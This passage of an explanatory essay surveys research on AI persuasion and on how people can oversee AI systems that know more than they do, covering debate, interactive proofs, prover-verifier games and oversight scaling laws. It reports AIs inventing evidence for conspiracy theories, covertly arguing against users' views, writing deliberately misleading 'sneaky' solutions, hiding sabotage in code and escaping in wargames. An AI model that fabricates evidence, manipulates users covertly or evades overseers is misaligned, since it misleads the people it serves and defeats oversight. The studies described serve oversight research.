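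Kahan and colleagues showed participants the same data, telling some that it came from a trial of a skin treatment and others that it came from a study of a gun-control ban. With the skin treatment, people who were good with numbers did better. With the ban, answers became less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was widest among the most numerate. The researchers concluded that these people used their skill selectively. For example, someone might accept the answer that looks right at first if it suits her side, and do the division to check it only if it doesn't.

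Later studies give less support to the idea that teaching people to reason better could make them better at resisting what they don't want to hear. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but found no good evidence that this tendency grows with numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a modified version with 746 people in Western Europe, using immigration policy instead of gun control. They also found the political bias, but no extra polarisation among the most numerate.

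The bias may be partly reasonable. Someone with good grounds for thinking that a policy works should double-check a table that seems to show the opposite. Nobody in Kahan's experiment explained the mistake to the people who made it, so the results show how people read unwelcome evidence on their own, but not whether they would reject a good explanation of it.

### Arguments tailored to one believer

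Conspiracy theories seemed an even harder case because corrections usually have modest effects on belief in them. Psychologists often attributed this to the needs such theories meet, such as a sense of belonging or control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the corrections had not been good enough. A general leaflet is unlikely to address the particular detail a believer may have in mind, such as the temperature at which steel weakens, but a language model can respond to whatever the believer brings up.

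Their experiments worked like this:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them.
2. The AI condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
3. The participant and the AI exchanged several messages, in which the AI answered the evidence the participant had given.
4. The participant rated the same statement again.

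According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the experiments involved 2,190 conspiracy believers, and conversations with an AI reduced their belief by 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

This was the first strong evidence that conspiracy believers would listen. Costello and colleagues found that belief also fell in conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered, and that the conversation affected even people with deeply entrenched beliefs. But a fall of a fifth takes someone from 80 to 64, still on the believing side of the scale. The psychologist Robbie Sutton made this point to Science News, in *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He compared a conspiracy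 theory to junk food, which people eat without satisfying their hunger, and argued that the longings behind the belief remain.

Sutton's account suggests that people would soon return to the old theory or find another to replace it. They did neither over two months, and their belief in other theories fell. The needs he describes may well exist, but they did not stop people from changing their minds.

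Other studies have tested the method where it might be expected to fail. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried it on beliefs rooted in centuries of religious and ethnic prejudice. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried it on events so recent that little debunking material existed. They recruited 1,514 believers soon after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. The conversations worked there too, although the AI sometimes had to admit that nobody yet knew the answer.

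### What changed their minds

The AI in these experiments was polite, patient, fluent and apparently neutral, as well as well informed. Any of these qualities could have been responsible. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed them one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
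| AI informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but then relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the first responders on 9/11. If people had mainly been deferring to a machine they trusted, being told that the theory was false should have changed their minds more. The experiment was too small to rule out smaller effects from the other qualities, because each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the original effect.

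In a second experiment, with 903 people and a newer model, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation and 11.8 after a single tailored message. Adjusted for changes in the control group, the message's effect was about 79% of the conversation's. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found a larger advantage for conversation on British political issues, where it was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message. Both results suggest that most of the effect comes from what the AI tells people, and that letting people reply adds to it.

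The second experiment also tested the part of the original claim about social habit. Participants reported how many of the people close to them agreed with their theory. Among the quarter with the most support, the conversation still reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did. The overall figure was about 13, so agreement from friends and family may make a belief harder to change, but the difference could be due to chance. Belief fell even among people with little trust in AI, by an estimated 10.7 points when Costello and colleagues pooled this experiment with the two from 2024.

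Participants were online volunteers, and the most committed believers may never sign up for such a study. Most participants did not abandon their theory. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

Elections involve group loyalty more directly. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 election, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10. Chatbots told not to use facts were again far less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the research, said the results "go against the dominant narrative in political psychology", which holds that people ignore facts that conflict with their loyalties. The smaller American effect is partly consistent with that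 view, but American voters may also have already heard most of the arguments.

### The same method in the service of falsehood

People who respond to evidence should be harder to convince of something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that this was not so on average. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for it or against it. These are the results for versions of GPT-4o, in points on the same scale:

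| Version of the AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI argued for a conspiracy theory, it often invented its evidence. Participants found these arguments stronger and more informative than the arguments against the theory, perhaps partly because the AI was agreeing with something they already half believed. Among later models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for the theory and lowered belief by 14 points.

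Telling the AI to be accurate did not completely remove the effect, because it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. For example, someone could learn, correctly, that the government once ran secret weather experiments and conclude, though it doesn't follow, that the government now sprays chemicals from airliners.

The truth had some advantages. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguments in favour moved 7% that far. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell to about six points below where it had started. But the corrections came immediately and from the same kind of source, and people outside a laboratory are seldom corrected so quickly.

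These results change the explanation, because the participants were willing to listen, perhaps too willing, but lacked a way to tell good evidence from bad. That is mainly a lack of preparation, and it also makes it hard for people to judge a more knowledgeable AI's answers.

### Debate champions and covert persuasion

An AI can also be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

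The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation but were not significantly more persuasive. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

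People read several times faster than they type, so a human persuader can't write fast enough to use all of a reader's capacity, but an AI can. In these conversations, the explainer was slower than the reader, so an AI teacher might gain as much from its speed as an AI persuader does.

Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, but it was more closely related to the total than to the number that were accurate. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up. The AI's speed may have contributed, since someone who gets 294 words at once has little time to question each claim.

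When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The reduction in conspiracy belief seems to have lasted better, at least for two months. Perhaps a specific fact that undermines a belief is easier to retain than a general impression that one side has the better case.

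All these participants had agreed to sit through a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up;
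- an ordinary chatbot;
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved it by 21.

The two methods differ in more than secrecy. A covert chatbot has to wait for its subject to come up, so some users may have seen few of its arguments, and a hint in a chat about something else is easy to miss. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade. But the contrast fits the case of the AI tutors, which many students hardly used. People seem to accept a lot once they pay attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in such experiments has not appeared in the wider world. If so, one likely reason is that people's attention is hard to hold.

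### Why changed belief is not yet understanding

One participant in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories was 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99% after the AI argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the AI corrected itself. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and most people's views changed much less. Still, this participant appears to have gone along with whichever case came last, whereas someone who understood how aircraft leave trails of frozen water vapour would have had a reason to doubt the first.

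People can also change their behaviour without understanding more. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The AI generally told them to cut back, and its advice changed their planned and actual spending, but their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. They had mostly asked about their household budgets, so the AI gave them advice rather than lessons. The patient who takes her diuretic because her husband insists is likewise following advice without necessarily understanding the reasons for it.

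Asking people whether they have learned something is not enough to establish whether an AI has made them understand. In the debate experiments, the feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

Some participants in the conspiracy studies probably did gain some understanding. Someone might doubt the moon landings because the flag seems to wave in the wind, and the AI could explain that a rod along the top edge held it out. If she accepts this, she has lost one reason for doubt, but she may only be taking the AI's word. To show that she understands how to weigh such evidence, she would have to explain something the AI never mentioned, such as why the photographs show no stars. She might work out that a camera set for brightly lit ground would not pick up faint stars.

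A study of understanding would therefore need to test people on new cases, without help, and against a comparison group. Researchers could show everyone the same conspiracy theories and say which are false, but give the AI's reasons to only half the participants. Some weeks later, both groups would judge 40 unfamiliar theories without the AI, 20 of them false and 20 about real plots that investigators had documented. With the real plots included, someone who had only learned to reject every conspiracy theory would score just 50%. If the group given reasons averaged 70% and the other group 58%, the effect of the explanations would be 12 percentage points. Participants should also have to say what evidence would change their answers, which is hard to do by guessing.

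The existing studies come closest to measuring understanding when they track beliefs the AI did not discuss. In the 2024 study, belief in other conspiracy theories also fell, and the work on assassinations suggests that one conversation may make people less susceptible to theories about later events. People may have learned to ask better questions, but it is equally possible that they became warier of all conspiracy theories, including true ones.

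### When a leading scientist dies

Scientists are better prepared than almost anyone, and their profession rewards them for following evidence. Yet the physicist Max Planck, who founded quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents die and a generation that grew up with it replaces them, not because the opponents are persuaded. If Planck was right, even a superhuman AI might have to wait for a new generation of experts to accept what it had found.

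*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happened in the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died while still active. They came from a pool of 12,935 leading scientists, chosen by measures such as funding, citations and membership of national academies. They died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, and about two in five of the deaths were sudden.

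The researchers defined each scientist's subfields using software that groups papers by subject, based on keywords and the words in titles and abstracts. It doesn't use data on who worked with whom or who cited whom. The researchers then compared each subfield with similar ones whose leading scientist had not died. Suppose outsiders published 100 papers a year in a subfield before its star died and 112 afterward, while the number in a matched subfield rose from 100 to 103. The researchers would attribute nine of the 12 extra papers to the death, because the matched subfield also gained three.

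After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field, and scientists who had never worked with the star published more. An earlier version of the paper by Azoulay and colleagues reports an average increase of 8.6%. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and were not the star's established rivals. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

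This supports part of Planck's remark, since fields do seem to change direction more easily once a dominant figure has gone. But the study counted papers and citations, which can't show whether anyone refused to believe a new idea. The newcomers' ideas may have been no more correct than the star's, and some stars might have welcomed new ideas if anyone had proposed them.

The apparent mechanism also differs from Planck's. The prospect of challenging a famous scientist seems to have been enough to deter outsiders. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars kept them out by controlling grants or journals, and most newcomers entered fields whose star had been especially accomplished. Even after a star's death, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or publication, and there was weaker evidence of the same pattern in close-knit fields.

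Earlier studies tested Planck's idea more directly by checking whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept a revolutionary theory. Azoulay and colleagues report that these studies found little support for the idea. They suggest that scientists have much to lose by ignoring a revolutionary theory once it has appeared, while rivalry and politics can have more influence in ordinary research. Their own findings concern ordinary research in the life sciences, and they warn against applying them to fields organised differently, such as pure mathematics.

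### Individuals and institutions

People's unwillingness to take in an idea limits what an AI can convey to them, but less than the original claim suggests. A short conversation with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories even among people whose friends shared the belief, and older Go professionals improved after AI arrived, though less than younger ones. People seem most reluctant to give their attention. Learning a new theory in physics takes years of attention, while the policy conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues typically lasted 14 minutes. The persuasion experiments can't show whether someone who accepts a correction about the moon landings would also accept a discovery that made her life's work obsolete.

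For experts, institutions may be the larger obstacle. A scientist can find an outsider's idea convincing and still avoid it because she expects a hostile reviewer or needs a reference from the person it contradicts. Her colleagues may be avoiding it for the same reasons, and better arguments would do little for people who already agree in private. Go players, by contrast, can try a new move without a committee's approval, and they soon learn from the result of the game whether it was good.

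Neither obstacle supports the strong reading, since a person who won't listen might have understood if they had. Unwillingness can make people learn more slowly than their capacity alone would require, which fits the middle reading. But part of that delay comes from rules that people can change. A funder could reserve grants for newcomers to a field, or send their proposals to reviewers outside the circle of its leading scientist. Azoulay and colleagues' results suggest that such changes might let in some of the work that otherwise has to wait until that scientist dies, without anyone having to persuade the scientist first.

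## Judging an AI that knows more than its judges

In the conspiracy experiments, an AI was about as good at raising belief in a theory as at lowering it. So an AI's success in convincing people is poor evidence that it is right. This is a problem for *oversight*, which means catching an AI's mistakes and harmful behaviour. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that oversight depends on human judgement, and training on human approval can make answers more convincing without making them more correct. If people cannot understand everything a stronger system knows, they need another way to decide when to believe it. Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s.

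### How a weak checker can test a powerful prover

An *interactive proof* is a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has much less and does not trust the prover. An honest prover must be able to succeed if the statement is true, but if it is false, every prover must fail except with some small probability.

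Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She can test him like this:

1. She shows him one ball in each hand, then hides both behind her back.
2. She secretly tosses a coin and swaps the balls if it lands heads.
3. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, so he has a 1 in 2 chance of being right in each round. His chance of being right in all 20 rounds is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

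The woman has very good reason to believe her friend, but she still has not seen the colours. If someone handed her a third ball, she could not say which of the two it matched. She has checked the claim without understanding any more about the balls. Her evidence also shows only that her friend can tell the balls apart. He might be going by a scratch, and she can rule that out only if she thinks of it.

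Much harder claims have interactive proofs too. In 1990, Adi Shamir completed the proof of the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of problems whose answers a fast verifier can check through such a conversation. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. According to the theorem, the two sets are identical. They include the problem of deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. Searching every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe. A powerful enough prover could still convince a fast verifier that the position is winning, though the verifier might have no idea why.

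The method turns the question into claims about polynomials, which the verifier tests at random points. Two different straight lines cross at most once. If the prover describes the wrong line and the verifier tests one point chosen at random from a million, the verifier will miss the error at most one time in a million. The same idea works for more complicated curves, so even a small lie can be detected at almost every point.

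The theorem assumes that the question has an exact yes-or-no answer and that the verifier never makes a mistake. The prover must also be unable to predict the verifier's random choices. Because the theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, it does not guarantee that any real AI could supply the proof.

### When the checker is a person

People do make mistakes when they check things. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked out what this does to the guarantees. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that they do carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most:

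1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

For the balls, *q* is 1/2. If the woman makes a mistake in one round out of ten, *c* is 0.9, and a cheat has at most a 55% chance of surviving each round. His chance of surviving 20 rounds is still about 1 in 156,000 at most.

Her mistakes may hurt an honest friend more. One failed check ends the test, and her chance of getting through 20 rounds without a mistake is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so she could reject a true claim up to 88% of the time. Extra rounds protect her better against lies, but they also make her more likely to reject a true claim.

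Random checks are not always efficient, either. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI's schedule has any conflicts. She lists the requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and checks some at random. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the schedule breaks one. Each draw has a 1% chance of finding it, so she would need 299 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, and would do better to check all 100. The polynomial method avoids this problem by making one error visible almost everywhere, but nobody knows how to do the same for a business plan or a medical diagnosis.

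Where good random checks exist, they can be easier for a person than checking everything at once. Zhang and colleagues compare multiplying two matrices directly with running five quick random tests on the AI's answer. By their calculation, a person would accept a wrong answer at most 6.2% of the time with the direct method and 3.3% with the tests. But they assumed how much mental effort each method takes and tested no people.

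### Why finding a flaw may be easier

A second AI can do some of the checking. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge, either a person or a weaker AI, decides which is right. Supporters hope that a judge who can't follow a whole argument can still recognise a flaw when the opposing AI points it out.

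Suppose Alice adds up a million numbers and writes down every running total. If her final answer is wrong, at least one running total does not equal the previous total plus the next number. Bob points to one such total, and the judge checks it with one addition. If Alice made no mistake, any total Bob points to will pass the check.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For a computation of about a million simple steps, the judge needs to read only 23 bits. Twenty identify the step that Bob disputes, and the other three give that step's result and its two inputs. Doubling the computation's length adds one bit. The judge learns who is right, but almost nothing about why the answer is what it is.

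There is some evidence that pointing out flaws helps people with less exact tasks. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read an AI's criticisms.

But Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where. Suppose she argues that a number with hundreds of digits is prime by making a million claims, each ruling out factors in a certain range. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor, so Bob may know that one of her claims is false but not which one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules for handling this sort of argument while asking the human judge few questions.

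*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a person may be unable to distinguish the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond that person's reasoning. Alice's sum avoids this problem because each step is simple, however long the calculation is, but an argument about economics may have no steps that simple.

### Experiments with debate

The best-known early results are from 2024, when Akbir Khan and colleagues had AIs debate questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. But the judges could have understood the stories if they had been able to read them, and the debaters could quote from the text. The experiment therefore shows that debate can give people missing information, which is easier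 than helping them judge ideas they can't follow.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in the same year. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the false statement half the time.

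| Type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a related question afterward | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from the weighted vote were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each), but the judges still weren't very accurate. The percentages for the ordinary debate are consistent with 38 correct answers out of 92 before it and 53 afterward. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 53 or more correct about 9% of the time. Debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, but it may not have made individual judges more accurate than chance.

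The related question comes closest to a test of understanding. For example, a participant might read a debate about whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported early research. The participant would then have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who had learned that supersonic airliners once carried passengers could work out the answer without understanding much about the subject. The final score of 58.4% was also not significantly above chance.

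Judges had some sense of when they were right. Across the debate and group experiments, they were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, but 74.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could get more reliable judgements by keeping only the confident ones, but this would leave many questions undecided.

Debate also did better in an earlier study of disputed claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). It raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

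The single adviser in these comparisons is a weak baseline because it is told to defend the wrong answer half the time, unlike the chatbots people usually consult. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared several kinds of assistance with consulting a strong model that was free to give its own answer. In two studies with human judges, none of them had an overall advantage over that model. Debate may help protect against an adviser that might be lying, but evidence that it beats a capable, honest one is lacking.

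Developers might prefer AI judges because they are cheaper and faster, but debate has had mixed effects on their accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change was not statistically significant. These judges probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less to gain than people did.

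Debate may also be useful in training, even with imperfect judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Carro et al., 2026) found that training with debate led to less *reward hacking* than training with standard feedback from an AI. In reward hacking, an AI exploits flaws in how its trainers score it.

### Training an AI to be easy to check

Developers can also train an AI to give answers that are easier to check. *Legibility* is how easily a person can follow and check an AI's answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to improve it on school maths problems with known answers. They trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, in a loop:

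1. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it finds convincing.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start another round.

The verifier learns from the solutions that fooled it, so the same trick rarely works twice. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three. This made the father 75, and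 a reader who checked only the multiplication would miss the mistake.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as judging solutions from a less heavily trained prover. After legibility training, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

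When trained to be legible, the prover gained only half as much accuracy as it would have from training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%.

Kim and Lee avoided most of that loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns to get the right answer, and a translator rewrites its solution to make it easier to check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer and make it convincing to a verifier. As in the older method, it also plays a sneaky role, arguing for wrong answers so that the verifier learns to catch them. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's version of the older method. In its work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude similarly found the proof first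 and produced a readable version afterward.

Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues tested people, but only on school maths. Both methods need problems whose answers the trainers already know, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to check an AI on questions nobody else can answer.

A reader may learn very little from a legible solution. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasons, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. Their participants only judged whether solutions were correct. Researchers could test whether legible solutions also help people understand by asking the same participants to solve similar problems on their own.

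### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well a weaker AI can oversee a stronger one. They had AIs of different abilities play four games and measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. With a gap of 400 points, the stronger model should win about ten of these votes for every one it loses. These are the estimated success rates for the overseer at that gap:

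| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate had a much higher success rate than the other games, but at this gap it beat guessing, which is right 50% of the time, by less than two percentage points. All four rates fell further as the gap widened. They also assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. A chain fails if any link fails, so two links that each work 90% of the time succeed together only 81% of the time.

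Some results are more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning over the judge, as expected when the two sides are evenly matched. A developer could therefore improve oversight by improving the judge. In the coding game, stronger attackers succeeded more often mainly because their sabotage worked, not because they hid it better.

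Every player in these games was an AI, and the models are now old. The attackers were also told to misbehave, and an AI with its own reasons to deceive may act differently. The study supports the general expectation that oversight gets harder as the gap grows, but it doesn't show how large a gap a human judge could handle.

Some ability gap may help. Carro and colleagues report that in Kenton's 2024 experiments, debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for evidence that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues' training was stable when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable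 with a ten-thousandth, and the verifier did not get harder to fool when the two had equal amounts.

These results resemble the cognitive window for explanations, because a judge can be too weak to benefit from help or too strong to need it. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study don't fit this pattern neatly, since they presumably had the largest gap in ability and still benefited. But people differ from AI judges in more than ability, and the researchers did not vary the gap directly.

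### Who decides what to check

If checking were enough, limits on human understanding would matter much less for oversight. Lean can already confirm a proof that nobody has read, and the colour-blind woman can test a claim about colours she will never see. Even if the strong reading were true, people could get reliable answers to many exact questions without understanding the reasons for them.

But random checks can guarantee only that the AI has met the requirements someone thought to list. The organiser in Zhang and colleagues' paper writes her list before the conversation starts, so that the AI cannot influence what she checks. If she forgets to include lunch, the schedule could meet every requirement and still leave no time for it.

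For many tasks, nobody can write a complete list of criteria. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that people often describe what they want in subjective or vague terms, so a person has to judge the result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from safety research, in which researchers want to know whether a new AI is *scheming*, or secretly pursuing its own goals. They can divide the question into smaller ones, such as how relevant a particular experiment is, but experts may disagree about those too. Dividing the question helps only if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and it is unclear how often they can in this kind of research.

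Oversight therefore needs understanding, but people may need to understand the question much better than the answer. The patient with the blood-pressure cuff can check that her tablets work without knowing how, but she has to know why her blood pressure matters and what else could go wrong. If the tablets lowered her blood pressure but damaged her kidneys, the cuff would not show the damage, and she would need a blood test.

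On the middle reading, people can learn what they need to choose good checks, but their time is limited and would be better spent learning how a system could cause harm than trying to follow everything it discovers. On the strong reading, some harms might depend on ideas that no person could learn. People could still look for consequences they understand, such as deaths or financial losses, but they might notice these only after the harm had begun.

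AI could help people choose what to check, especially when they need only a reminder. If the organiser forgets lunch, a second AI could point out that the schedule has no break, and she would see the problem at once. A second AI would help less if the two disagreed about whether a check mattered and she could not follow their reasons. She would then have to decide which AI to believe, as Carro and colleagues' judges did, and those judges were often wrong.
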